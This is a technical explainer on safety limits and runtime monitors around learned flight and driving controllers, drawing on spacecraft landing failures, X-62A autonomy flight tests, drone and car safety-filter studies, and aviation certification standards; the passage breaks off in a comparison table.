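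The lander had slowed to less than 1 metre per second and was upright, as planned. At that speed, it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then probably fell. An object falling from 5 kilometres in the Moon's gravity would hit the surface at roughly 125 metres per second.

ispace had chosen a new landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021. The company ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The rejection threshold therefore depended on assumptions about the terrain that no longer held, although the filter itself worked as its designers had intended.

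### Schiaparelli

The European lander Schiaparelli descended towards Mars on 19 October 2016. Its parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). As the lander swung under the parachute, it rotated faster than its inertial sensors could measure.

The sensors raised a flag to indicate this. According to the inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the software assumed that the lander was rotating at the maximum measurable rate for as long as the flag was set, when it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the calculated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were nearly upside down.

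The project had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, which simulations before the flight had shown to be possible, that would add only about 2 degrees of error. An error of 165 degrees corresponds to more than a second at that rate. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when the unit was accepted, and nobody had tested this behaviour after delivery. The inquiry board concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted as long as expected.

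The radar altimeter measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted this distance into altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's calculated angle from the vertical. That angle was 165 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.97, so a measured distance of 4,000 metres became an altitude of about −3,860 metres.

A check between the radar and inertial data failed for more than five seconds. The designers had considered only the radar as a possible cause of such a disagreement. Since landing was impossible without the radar, the software used the radar readings anyway and combined them with the wrong attitude. This produced a negative altitude, which met the condition for releasing the parachute.

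The thrusters started, but the software switched them off after three seconds because the lander's energy, which it calculated from altitude and vertical speed, was low. With gravity of about 3.7 metres per second squared, the estimated altitude of −3,860 metres contributed about −14,300 joules per kilogram. Even a speed of 100 metres per second would add only 5,000, so the total was far below zero. Schiaparelli was actually about 3.7 kilometres up. It fell for 34 seconds and hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

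The earlier steps did not depend on the altitude estimate. The lander used measured deceleration to detect the atmosphere and open its parachute, and a timer released the front heat shield 40 seconds later. These steps worked, which supports using on-board measurements where possible. The energy condition failed because it depended on the altitude estimate, which was wrong.

### Ingenuity

NASA designed the Ingenuity helicopter for up to five test flights on Mars over flat, pebbly ground, but it flew 72 times. According to NASA, the helicopter navigated with inertial sensors and a downward-facing camera that tracked features on the ground.

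On Flight 70, on 22 December 2023, Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Its navigation system was beginning to have difficulty but still performed within the range of earlier flights. On Flight 71, similar problems triggered an emergency landing. SpaceNews reports that the helicopter landed with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times its design limit. It showed no obvious damage.

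Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop. Science News' *NASA’s Ingenuity helicopter officially ends its mission on Mars* says the flight was meant to work out where the helicopter was. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres and began descending after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

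With a sideways speed limit of 0.5 metres per second, an undetected acceleration error of 0.04 metres per second squared would use up the whole margin in about 13 seconds. In Mars's gravity, a tilt error of about 0.6 degrees is enough to cause an acceleration error of that size.

JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that the helicopter most likely landed on a slope with a high sideways speed and then tipped so abruptly that the load broke all four rotor blades. The investigators had little data, and earlier damage or fatigue may have contributed.

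An emergency landing was a poor fallback over this terrain because a safe touchdown required the speed measurement that the helicopter had lost. Hovering would not have helped either, because the sand below would have stayed featureless. A limit on where the helicopter could fly would have been more useful, but it would have had to apply before the helicopter flew over the sand.

### How plausibility checks can reject the truth

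A plausibility check compares a reading with a prediction and rejects the reading if they differ by more than a threshold. This is useful when an altimeter gives a single reading of 900 metres between two readings of 60 metres.

But suppose a drone with a 20-metre threshold is flying 60 metres above the ground and crosses the edge of a quarry 40 metres deep. The altimeter correctly reads 100 metres. This differs from the predicted 60 metres by more than the threshold, so the software rejects the reading and keeps its prediction. Nothing corrects the prediction, so the software rejects every later reading until the drone leaves the quarry. Hakuto-R's software rejected its rangefinder's readings in a similar way.

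*3-D Relative Localization for Multi-Robot Systems with Angle and Self-Displacement Measurements* (2026) infers that a sensor has failed if its readings are outliers at several consecutive moments, but a working sensor also produces this pattern when the prediction is wrong. If flying over a quarry produces the same readings as a broken altimeter, no threshold can distinguish the two.

Always trusting the sensor would also be unsafe. ispace lost its second lander in June 2025, when the laser rangefinder delivered valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. ispace (2025) ruled out the guidance software as the cause and says the rangefinder probably deteriorated in flight or never performed as well as expected.

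The threshold can be made to grow with the inertial error since the last accepted reading. With a bias of 0.01 metres per second squared, the drone over the quarry would accept its altimeter again after 63 seconds, but it could also accept a broken altimeter this way. A threshold that starts wide enough to allow for a 3-kilometre cliff will miss any altimeter error smaller than 3 kilometres.

The Schiaparelli board recommended checks based on what is physically possible. For example, the altitude can't be negative, and it can't drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. Such checks are less likely to reject a true value than checks based on expected terrain, but they still depend on where zero is set. A drone that sets its height to zero at take-off can correctly show a negative height after flying down into a valley.

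They also don't identify which input is wrong. If Schiaparelli's software had responded to the negative altitude by rejecting the radar, it would have discarded the correct measurement and kept the wrong attitude estimate. The board pointed out that the lander was receiving radar echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if it had been upside down. The board believed the software could have used the radar to correct the attitude estimate, and that the lander might then still have landed.

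If the conflict can't be resolved, the drone over the quarry can apply its minimum-altitude limit as if it were at 60 metres, which only makes it fly higher than necessary. A lander can't wait indefinitely, but its software can require independent evidence before taking an irreversible action. Schiaparelli switched off its thrusters 71 seconds before its expected landing time, so a comparison with the planned timeline could have exposed the error. The same comparison probably wouldn't have helped Hakuto-R, because its descent appeared to go to plan until the scheduled landing time.

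## What have tests with learned controllers found?

A test can show whether a fixed limit would save the drone in the fog only if a learned controller reaches that limit while its measurements are poor. The best-known flight tests, on a modified F-16, used learned controllers and fixed limits, but the measurements were apparently sound. Researchers have falsified measurements mainly in simulation. In one of those studies, a fixed filter on the commands made almost no difference.

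### Dogfights in a modified F-16

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. The aviation news site The Aviationist reports that learned agents flew it 12 times in December 2022 against simulated opponents. In September 2023, agents flew dogfights against a real F-16 with a human pilot.

The agents had learned to dogfight by practicing in billions of simulations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the team added one before the live flights.

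The X-62A has a safety system from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Current, an aviation industry publication, reports that the team left it unchanged for the learned agents. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), which analyses a planned test on the X-62A or a Learjet, explains that these limits enclose a smaller region than the aircraft's full envelope, which leaves the pilot room to recover. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that things still look bad at first after a trip, then slowly get better.

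The dogfights also had a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, according to *Autonomy for the World* (2025) by Shield AI, one of the companies that trained the agents. Both were "knock-it-off" criteria, which means an engagement had to end if an aircraft violated either one.

These two limits need very different measurements. The tests took place at Edwards Air Force Base, where the ground is about 2,300 feet above sea level. Even if the 10,000-foot floor is measured from sea level, it is about 7,700 feet above the ground, which is enough for more than two pull-ups as deep as the F-22's, which used 2,790 feet. An altimeter error of 280 feet, like the one in Paris, would hardly matter.

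The separation limit leaves much less room for error. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. If that was their closing speed, they could have reached the 1,000-foot limit in less than 0.6 seconds, and a position report 0.1 seconds old would have been wrong by 176 feet.

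### What the dogfights show about the limits

Kohler counts 21 test flights, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The safety pilots could disconnect the agents at any time but never had to during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine, reporting on a briefing by officials, instead counts 21 flights before the dogfights began, and says the pilots did not have to take over during those flights either. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that DARPA, the US military research agency that ran the programme, claims in a video that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Officials would not say how often the agents won.

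These figures are weak evidence about the limits because they count pilot takeovers, not automatic safety trips. Shield AI describes "near-zero" safety violations as a priority but does not say how many occurred. If the agents never reached a limit, the flights did not test the safeguard. Even for the agents, 21 flights without a takeover are weak evidence. If the flights were independent and representative, pilots might still have to take over in up to 13 per cent of similar flights, at 95 per cent confidence. The fallback also included a trained pilot, which a delivery drone does not have.

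DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the agents' first flights but some differences from the simulations. Pilots later found that an agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot and suggested a rule that ties closing speed to distance. Shield AI's engineers built this rule into the agent's training and reported immediate improvements. Such training can keep a controller away from a limit, but it does not enforce it.

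Sensing in the X-62A tests was probably good. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, says the X-62A did not then integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The 2022 safety analysis also allowed the planned flights only in weather clear enough to fly by sight.

### A pilot who attacked the limits

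The most direct test of limits on the X-62A used a human pilot instead of a learned agent. Over five flights in September 2024, the pilot tried to descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, leave a permitted area and exceed limits on g-force. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports success at all 14 test points, apart from small overshoots in g-force.

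Their safeguard, Guardrails, is based on barrier functions but avoids the optimisation problem that most such filters solve. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest margin h that the aircraft would have to any limit along the way. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

The designer chooses the constant β. Far from every limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At a limit, λ is 1 and only the backup command is used.

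Suppose β is 0.01 per foot and the aircraft's wings are level. The pilot pushes the nose down with a command of 0.2 g, and the backup command is 1.5 g. With a margin of 100 feet, λ is 0.37, so the aircraft receives a command of 0.68 g and its path still curves downwards. With a margin of 30 feet, λ is 0.74, so the aircraft receives 1.16 g and its path curves upwards.

Because both commands still had some effect near the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot kept pushing. Giving the backup more authority would have reduced this, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control. They also found that the filter started to act relatively far from the floor. The g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because Guardrails capped only the command and modelled the aircraft's response too simply. A lower cap on the command would have left a margin for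 the overshoot, as a floor's trigger height does for delay.

The proof holds for any main controller whose commands change smoothly enough with the aircraft's state, so a neural network could replace the pilot. However, the proof assumes that the measured state is correct, and the aircraft model ignores wind. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses a related filter to help a network trained by reinforcement learning avoid another aircraft, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

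### Intercepts with a real infrared sensor

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its own learned agent had flown the X-62A through a missile-evasion scenario, with more than 100 test points. The Aviationist reports that this project, HAVE REMY, also tested algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor could detect unfamiliar conditions before the aircraft reaches any limit. Lockheed Martin did not say in the announcement how well the algorithms worked.

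In April 2026, a project called HAVE HEAT tested an agent with a real sensor. An infrared pod tracked a T-38 jet, and the agent used the data to fly the X-62A into an intercept position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

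A test with a real sensor does not necessarily test degraded sensing, and neither account mentions a lost track, a false target or an intervention by the safety system. Infrared sensors generally measure a target's direction much better than its distance, so data that can guide an agent to an intercept may be too poor for a monitor that enforces a minimum separation.

A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested enhanced safety rules that stop an autonomous vehicle from violating limits set by its user, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The project also installed another company's agent on the aircraft. Kohler does not say whether the agent ever reached a limit or how the rules responded.

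### Taxiing by camera

An earlier demonstration made a learned controller fail on purpose. A network known as TaxiNet used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft was from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and this estimate guided the steering. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how a team at the aerospace company Collins surrounded the network with monitors that estimated the same distance by conventional methods:

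| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the system uses it | What it takes from the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up the measured velocity | Normally | Occasional corrections to its position |
| Computer vision | Detects the centreline in the image | When satellite navigation is missing or less accurate | Everything |
| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration | When the other two are unavailable | Sometimes its starting value |

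The software always used the monitor with the most reliable estimate. It predicted where the aircraft would be if it stopped, and ordered the aircraft to slow down or halt if that point was too far from the centreline.

Slowing down gives the monitor more time. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and points 10 degrees away from the centreline. It needs 25 metres to stop and moves 4.3 metres sideways while braking. At 5 metres per second, it needs 6.25 metres and moves 1.1 metres sideways. The system can therefore wait for the network or the monitor to improve its estimate and avoid unnecessary stops on a runway.

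For the demonstration, the team trained one network only on morning images and tested it at 4 pm, then trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Another monitor checked whether the current image resembled the training images, which helped determine when the system returned to normal operation.

These tests support the basic idea of the safeguard, because conventional measurements revealed the network's errors. But the unfamiliar images caused problems only for the network, so the tests do not show what happens when the monitors' own measurements are poor. If glare hid the centreline, the computer-vision monitor could fail together with the network, since both use the camera. Its error could also reach the satellite monitor through a correction. If satellite navigation then failed too, only the inertial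 monitor would be left, and it can work alone for only a short time because it drifts.

The team planned to apply the same architecture to collision avoidance. A network would propose an escape route of five waypoints, and a monitor and a conventional avoidance function would serve as the safeguard. The design used ADS-B, in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. If the network and its monitor both relied on these broadcasts, a false position could cause errors in both.

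### Sixty-five drones with falsified positions

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated this danger for delivery drones. In each run, about 65 drones flew along crossing and merging routes, and each received the positions and speeds broadcast by nearby drones. Once a second, a network on each drone instructed it to slow down by 2.57 metres per second, keep its speed or speed up by the same amount. The study counted a near-collision when two drones came within 100 metres of each other.

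The researchers trained the network with accurate positions, then falsified the positions and speeds to make other drones appear further away and less likely to collide. The severity of the falsification, R, ranged from 0 to 1. At R = 1, each coordinate could be wrong by up to 60 metres and each speed by up to 2 metres per second. At R = 0.7, these limits were 42 metres and 1.4 metres per second.

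Both safeguards in the study first calculated the most dangerous situation that would fit the reports. The action filter then tested the network's command against a barrier condition in this worst case and replaced the command if it failed. The observation filter instead gave the worst case to the network as input and carried out whatever command the network produced.

Suppose two drones are 120 metres apart, and the attacker shifts each reported position 42 metres directly away from the other. The network then receives a distance of 204 metres. An observation filter that allows for errors of 42 metres moves both positions back, so the network receives the correct distance and can react. But if the drones really are 204 metres apart and there is no attack, the same correction makes them appear 120 metres apart. The network may then brake a drone unnecessarily, which in dense traffic can bring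 it too close to another one.

With the action filter, the number of near-collisions was statistically indistinguishable from the number without any filter, whatever error bound the researchers assumed. The observation filter, set for a severity of 0.7, gave these results over 100 runs per setting:

| Actual severity R | Near-collisions per run, no filter | Near-collisions per run, observation filter |
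|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over severity levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average closest distance between drones also rose from 250 to 375 metres. But the filter worked well only with a suitable error bound. When it allowed only for a severity of 0.1, near-collisions stayed frequent at an actual severity of 0.25 or more. Allowing for a severity of 1 led to more near-collisions in good conditions than using the network without the filter.

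The increase from 0.02 to 0.08 with accurate navigation is an increase from 2 to 8 near-collisions in 100 runs. If the true rates were equal and the events were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time, so the increase could be due to chance.

At an attack severity of 0.5, the filter prevents 0.30 near-collisions per run, but it adds 0.06 per run when navigation is accurate. If this increase is real, it matters a great deal, because navigation is usually accurate. A filter that is always on would reduce the total number of near-collisions only if such attacks affected more than one run in six. A designer could vary the filter's correction with the receiver's protection level, but a spoofed receiver may report a low protection level for a false position.

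### Why the action filter did not help

The action filter's barrier function for two drones is

h = d² − 100² − α·d·c

where d is their distance in metres, c is the speed at which they approach each other, and α sets how much weight the approach speed gets. The filter permits a command only if h loses no more than a fifth of its value in the next second.

The filter works in a simple case. Suppose one drone is catching up with another on the same route at 10 metres per second, and α is 5 seconds. At a distance of 190 metres, h is 16,600. If the drone keeps its speed, h falls to 13,400 one second later, just above the permitted minimum of 13,280. At 180 metres, keeping the same speed would reduce h to 10,400 after another second, below the new minimum of 10,720, so the filter makes the drone slow down.

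At a busy crossing, slowing down for one drone can let the drone behind get too close. Zongo and Wei argue that the network had learned to resolve such encounters over many steps, while the filter looked only one second ahead, so its corrections could interrupt a sequence of speed changes that would have worked. The observation filter corrected only the positions the network used and left the choice of speeds to the network.

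The results for different values of α fit this explanation. A larger α makes the filter respond earlier to fast-approaching drones. With α at 10 seconds, the action filter did about as well as no filter, and at 20 seconds it did worse. The observation filter did about equally well at every value, because the corrected positions mattered much more than the weight on the approach speed. But the action filter had fewer near-collisions at 1 second than at 10, so its poor result may be partly due to tuning.

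The filter almost always found a command that met its barrier condition. That should have prevented nearly all the near-collisions if all the assumptions behind the condition had held, so some of those assumptions probably failed. A likely one is that the other drone keeps its speed for the next second, because every drone in the simulation could change its speed each second. The assumed error bound was also smaller than the real error in some of the tests.

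### Does this count against fixed limits?

Zongo and Wei do not conclude that action filters are ineffective in general. Their filter used a hand-designed barrier with a network that had been trained without it, and they note that other researchers have had better results by training the two together. Their filter could also choose only among three speed changes. The drones had to stay on their routes and fly at 7.5 metres per second or faster, so the filter could not make them hover, climb or turn away.

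A minimum altitude is also easier to enforce than separation in dense traffic. The ground does not change speed in response to the drone, and climbing usually creates no new danger from the ground. The simulation did not test a minimum altitude, so its results do not show that one would fail under the same position errors.

The observation filter also depends on the network responding well to the corrected input. It worked because this network had learned to avoid other drones and only needed better information. In fog, the delivery drone's network might command a descent whatever height it receives. Correcting the height would then not help, but a rule that blocks the descent could still work. The observation filter has no guarantee, because nobody has proved what the network will do with the corrected input. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that an action filter may be preferable where a regulator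 requires a formal proof.

The test also did not falsify the drones' headings. An attacker who could do so might make a head-on encounter look like two drones crossing at an angle, and Zongo and Wei expect that this could defeat the filter.

### Correcting what a car perceives

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) also correct the input, but their controllers are conventional and only the perception is learned. In their simulation, a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. One network detected vehicles in the camera images and another detected lanes. The 54 scenarios combined three steering rules, three roads and six weather conditions.

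In simulation, all 54 scenarios ended safely when the controllers received the true positions. When they received the networks' estimates, only the nine scenarios in clear weather ended safely. In all 45 scenarios with fog and rain, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane, so the sensing was degraded in this test.

To correct the estimates, the researchers drove the simulated car for three hours in 20 weather conditions and recorded 5,000 pairs of estimated and true states. They used these pairs to train a third network, which takes an estimate and produces a set of true states that could have led to it. During operation, the software chooses the riskiest state in this set and gives it to the controller. If the estimated distance to the car ahead is 30 metres but the set runs from 22 to 34, the controller might receive 22 and brake earlier.

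This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, or 73 per cent, and the nine safe ones stayed safe. The corrected runs took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than runs with perfect perception. The success rate depended heavily on the steering rule:

| Steering rule | Unsafe scenarios without correction | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which steers towards a point ahead | 15 | 6 |
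| Stanley, which uses heading and distance from the lane centre | 15 | 12 |
| A simplified geometric rule | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues trace all 12 remaining failures to times when the set did not contain the true state. On test data, it contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. Unlike the conformal sets used for the taxiing shield, these sets have no calibrated probability of containing the true state, so that figure is not guaranteed to hold under new conditions.

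All three steering rules used the same perception networks and correction, so the differences probably come from where each rule takes the car. For example, a rule that cuts a bend more sharply may bring the car into positions that were rare in the training data. Wan and colleagues' warning that a calibration may not hold for another controller therefore applies here too.

### Correcting inputs or filtering commands

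Miao and colleagues prove that correcting the input keeps the car safe if three conditions hold: the set always contains the true state, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and any command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in every less risky one. Zongo and Wei's network does not meet the second condition, because it had two near-collisions in 100 runs even with accurate positions and no filter.

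The condition about the riskiest state can also fail. If a car could be 1 metre to the left or right of the lane's centre, both positions are equally risky, but they require opposite steering. The software would have to choose one position to correct for, and the correction could push the car out of its lane. The same conflict arises with a command filter, but the filter can detect that no steering command is safe at both positions and start a fallback action, such as braking.

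A designer could use both methods, though Zongo and Wei tested them only separately. The observation filter could help a capable network avoid most conflicts, and the action filter could still block an unsafe command. However, both filters would rely on the same assumed error bound, so they could fail together if the real error exceeded it.

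## What do certification rules and standards require?

To get permission to fly the delivery drone, a company must show a regulator that the drone is safe, even though nobody can fully verify its neural network. What the regulator can demand depends on whether a text is law, guidance or a voluntary standard, and several of the relevant texts were still drafts in 2026.

### Which texts are binding?

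ASTM, a standards organisation, publishes the text that deals most directly with safeguards around untrusted controllers. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269, describes how trusted components can limit an untrusted one. ASTM lists this edition as active. The standard is voluntary. A manufacturer can cite it in an application, but the regulator decides whether to accept it.

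The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working out what it means for aircraft. EASA's first proposal is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA still had to respond to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

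The first proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA classes a drone that flies with little or no human supervision as Level 3, or advanced automation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. The delivery drone's network therefore falls under the least settled part of the European material.

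The main American text for such drones is the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), a proposed rule known as Part 108 that covers low-altitude flights beyond the operator's sight. The final version has been under White House review since 10 July 2026, and the FAA must by law issue it by 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a transport department official said the final rule would closely match what was already public. The FAA also published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, but it sets out principles and plans, not requirements that a manufacturer can meet.

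European regulators accept the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for assessing riskier drone flights, as one way to comply with the law. For cars, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping took effect in January 2021 and is binding in the countries that apply it.

### Limits and fallbacks outside the learned part

F3269 uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. It requires a monitor, a switch, at least one fallback action and an input manager that checks the data these components use. The designer must develop all of them to the level of rigour set by a safety assessment. The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function. This can be a neural network, an off-the-shelf component that never went through aviation's usual development process, or the human pilot, as in the standard's example of a ground collision avoidance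 system.

The designer must set an inner boundary, where the fallback takes over, and an outer boundary, beyond which the safeguard has failed. For the drone, these correspond to the 39-metre trigger height and the 10-metre limit. The designer must also quantify every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

These components can protect the drone only in the conditions for which they were designed. The standard defines this coverage as

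D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

where D_M contains every operating condition in which at least one monitor can detect a problem, and D_RF contains every condition in which at least one fallback works. The safeguard covers only the conditions in both sets.

Suppose the drone is meant to fly between 40 and 120 metres above the ground in winds of up to 15 metres per second. One monitor uses a radio altimeter that works up to 100 metres. Another uses a laser altimeter that works up to 120 metres but not in fog. The fallback climb works in winds of up to 12 metres per second. In clear weather, the monitors and fallback together cover all the planned heights, but only in winds of up to 12 metres per second. In fog, the same wind limit applies, and they cover heights only up to 100 metres.

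F3269 requires the designer to use the safeguard only within its coverage. The company therefore has to keep the drone below 100 metres in fog or add a monitor that works higher up. If it chooses the 100-metre limit, something other than the network has to detect the fog. The company also has to ground the drone in stronger winds or find a better fallback.

A draft of the standard did not require fallback actions to be available. *ASTM F3269*, a paper Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues wrote during the revision, explains that the committee considered such guidance too prescriptive. The published edition, however, requires the fallback's output to be available when the monitor selects it. It also requires the fallback to use only data that has come through the input manager, so if a drone's altimeter data fails the checks, its fallback must work without that data.

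SORA starts from the area where the drone may fly and the buffer around it. PX4's inner and outer boundaries correspond to these two zones. At SORA's stricter containment levels, no single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer, whether or not its controller is learned. A company could use runtime assurance to meet this requirement. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest using it to enforce limits on altitude, speed and area by monitoring the aircraft's behaviour, without examining the complex function.

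Under the proposed Part 108, the FAA would also have to approve the area of operation in advance, and the drone would generally have to stay below 400 feet (122 metres) above the ground, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*.

### Must the safeguard have its own sensors?

Under F3269, a monitor can use data from uncertified sensors, such as a cheap satellite receiver, if an input manager checks the data first. The input manager must check that the values are valid, within range and consistent with known models of behaviour, and must calculate their accuracy and delay.

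Some of the most dangerous errors could pass these checks. If a drone is at 20 metres and its altimeter reads 45, the reading passes a range check because 45 metres is a plausible height. A comparison with the accelerometers can reveal a stuck altimeter, because the accelerometers register movement that the altimeter does not. But a constant error of 25 metres passes this comparison too, because the readings still change at the right rate.

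Consistency checks can also reject correct readings, as Hakuto-R's software did above the crater. F3269 requires these checks on all data but leaves the models and thresholds to the designer.

Under the standard, several monitors "may" use different methods and inputs, so this is optional. A company could follow the wording and still give the monitor the same altimeter as the network. The safety assessment might rule out a shared altimeter, since ARP4761, one of the methods F3269 refers to, includes a search for common causes of failure. The protection would then depend on how well the company did that search.

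SORA comes closer to requiring independent sensing. Its stricter containment levels take into account failures of external systems the drone relies on, such as satellite navigation. If losing the satellite signal could carry the drone past the buffer, the company needs another way to detect the problem or end the flight. A falsified signal is harder to deal with than a lost one. SORA does not require a separate sensor for every limit.

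A ceiling measured from the ground, as in Part 108, again raises the problem of choosing the right height reference. A drone that sets its barometric height to zero on a hill could exceed the ceiling over the valley below while its altimeter still showed a permitted height.

Drones could depend on data from other aircraft to avoid them. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) explains that drones would generally have the right of way over crewed aircraft, but not over aircraft that broadcast their position, and not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. A drone could use these broadcasts to avoid the aircraft, but the broadcast positions normally come from satellite navigation. Interference could therefore make both the drone's own position and the other aircraft's reported position wrong, much as in Zongo and Wei's simulation.

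The pilot of an aircraft that doesn't broadcast would often have to see the drone and give way. Many commenters objected to the new right-of-way rules, and the FAA reopened the consultation for two weeks in January 2026 to ask about right of way and collision avoidance. AVweb reports that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

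### What evidence does each approach require?

EASA asks for much more evidence about the network itself. The applicant first describes the network's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. According to Stefani (2026), EASA expects in its guidelines that the applicant will prove that this description is complete and that the system has been verified across all relevant conditions in it.

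This can take a lot of testing. If the drone's domain has six variables, such as height, speed, wind, rain, fog and light, and the company divides each into ten levels, there are a million combinations. At one minute of simulation each, a single computer would need almost two years. Using fewer levels would be quicker, but the tests might miss a thin layer of fog that causes the network to make errors.

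EASA's list also covers how the developer selected and labelled the training data, how the network behaves in abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect a decline in performance after approval. EASA expects people to have a clear role, training, alerts and a way to override the system, and cautions that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

Under F3269, the company must instead show that a monitor and a fallback work in every condition where the safeguard operates. The network may perform badly in fog as long as the safeguard works there. EASA's approach would require the company to verify the network in fog or exclude fog from the network's operating domain. A cautious company could collect both kinds of evidence.

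### Cars in poor visibility

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and respond to them, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. A single error in perception should not lead to a dangerous event, and the manufacturer has to explain how its design prevents this.

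If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a stop. For ordinary requests, it must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, but after a severe failure it may begin at once. At 60 kilometres per hour, the maximum speed in the original regulation, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds. The original minimum for forward sensing was 46 metres, so the system needs new measurements to keep driving while it waits.

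The car normally stops in its lane and brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that limit, stopping takes about 35 metres from 60 kilometres per hour and about 163 metres from 130, the maximum speed after a later amendment. If the lane markings are no longer visible, the car has to follow a suitable path based on the traffic and the road, so even this fallback depends on some remaining perception.

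In the United States, much of the scrutiny comes after crashes, when regulators investigate suspected defects. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in which sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million cars and examined whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect.

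Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so its fallback is the driver. It relies mainly on cameras, and glare that blocks their view of the road may also prevent the software from detecting that they are failing. At 100 kilometres per hour, a driver warned two seconds before a collision has 56 metres to notice the danger, react and brake.

### The texts compared

None of the requirements described here gives a safeguard a guaranteed set of sensors of its own:

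| Text and status | Independent limit or fallback? | Independent sensors? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269, voluntary standard | Yes, both | Optional | Coverage, timing and assurance of each trusted component |
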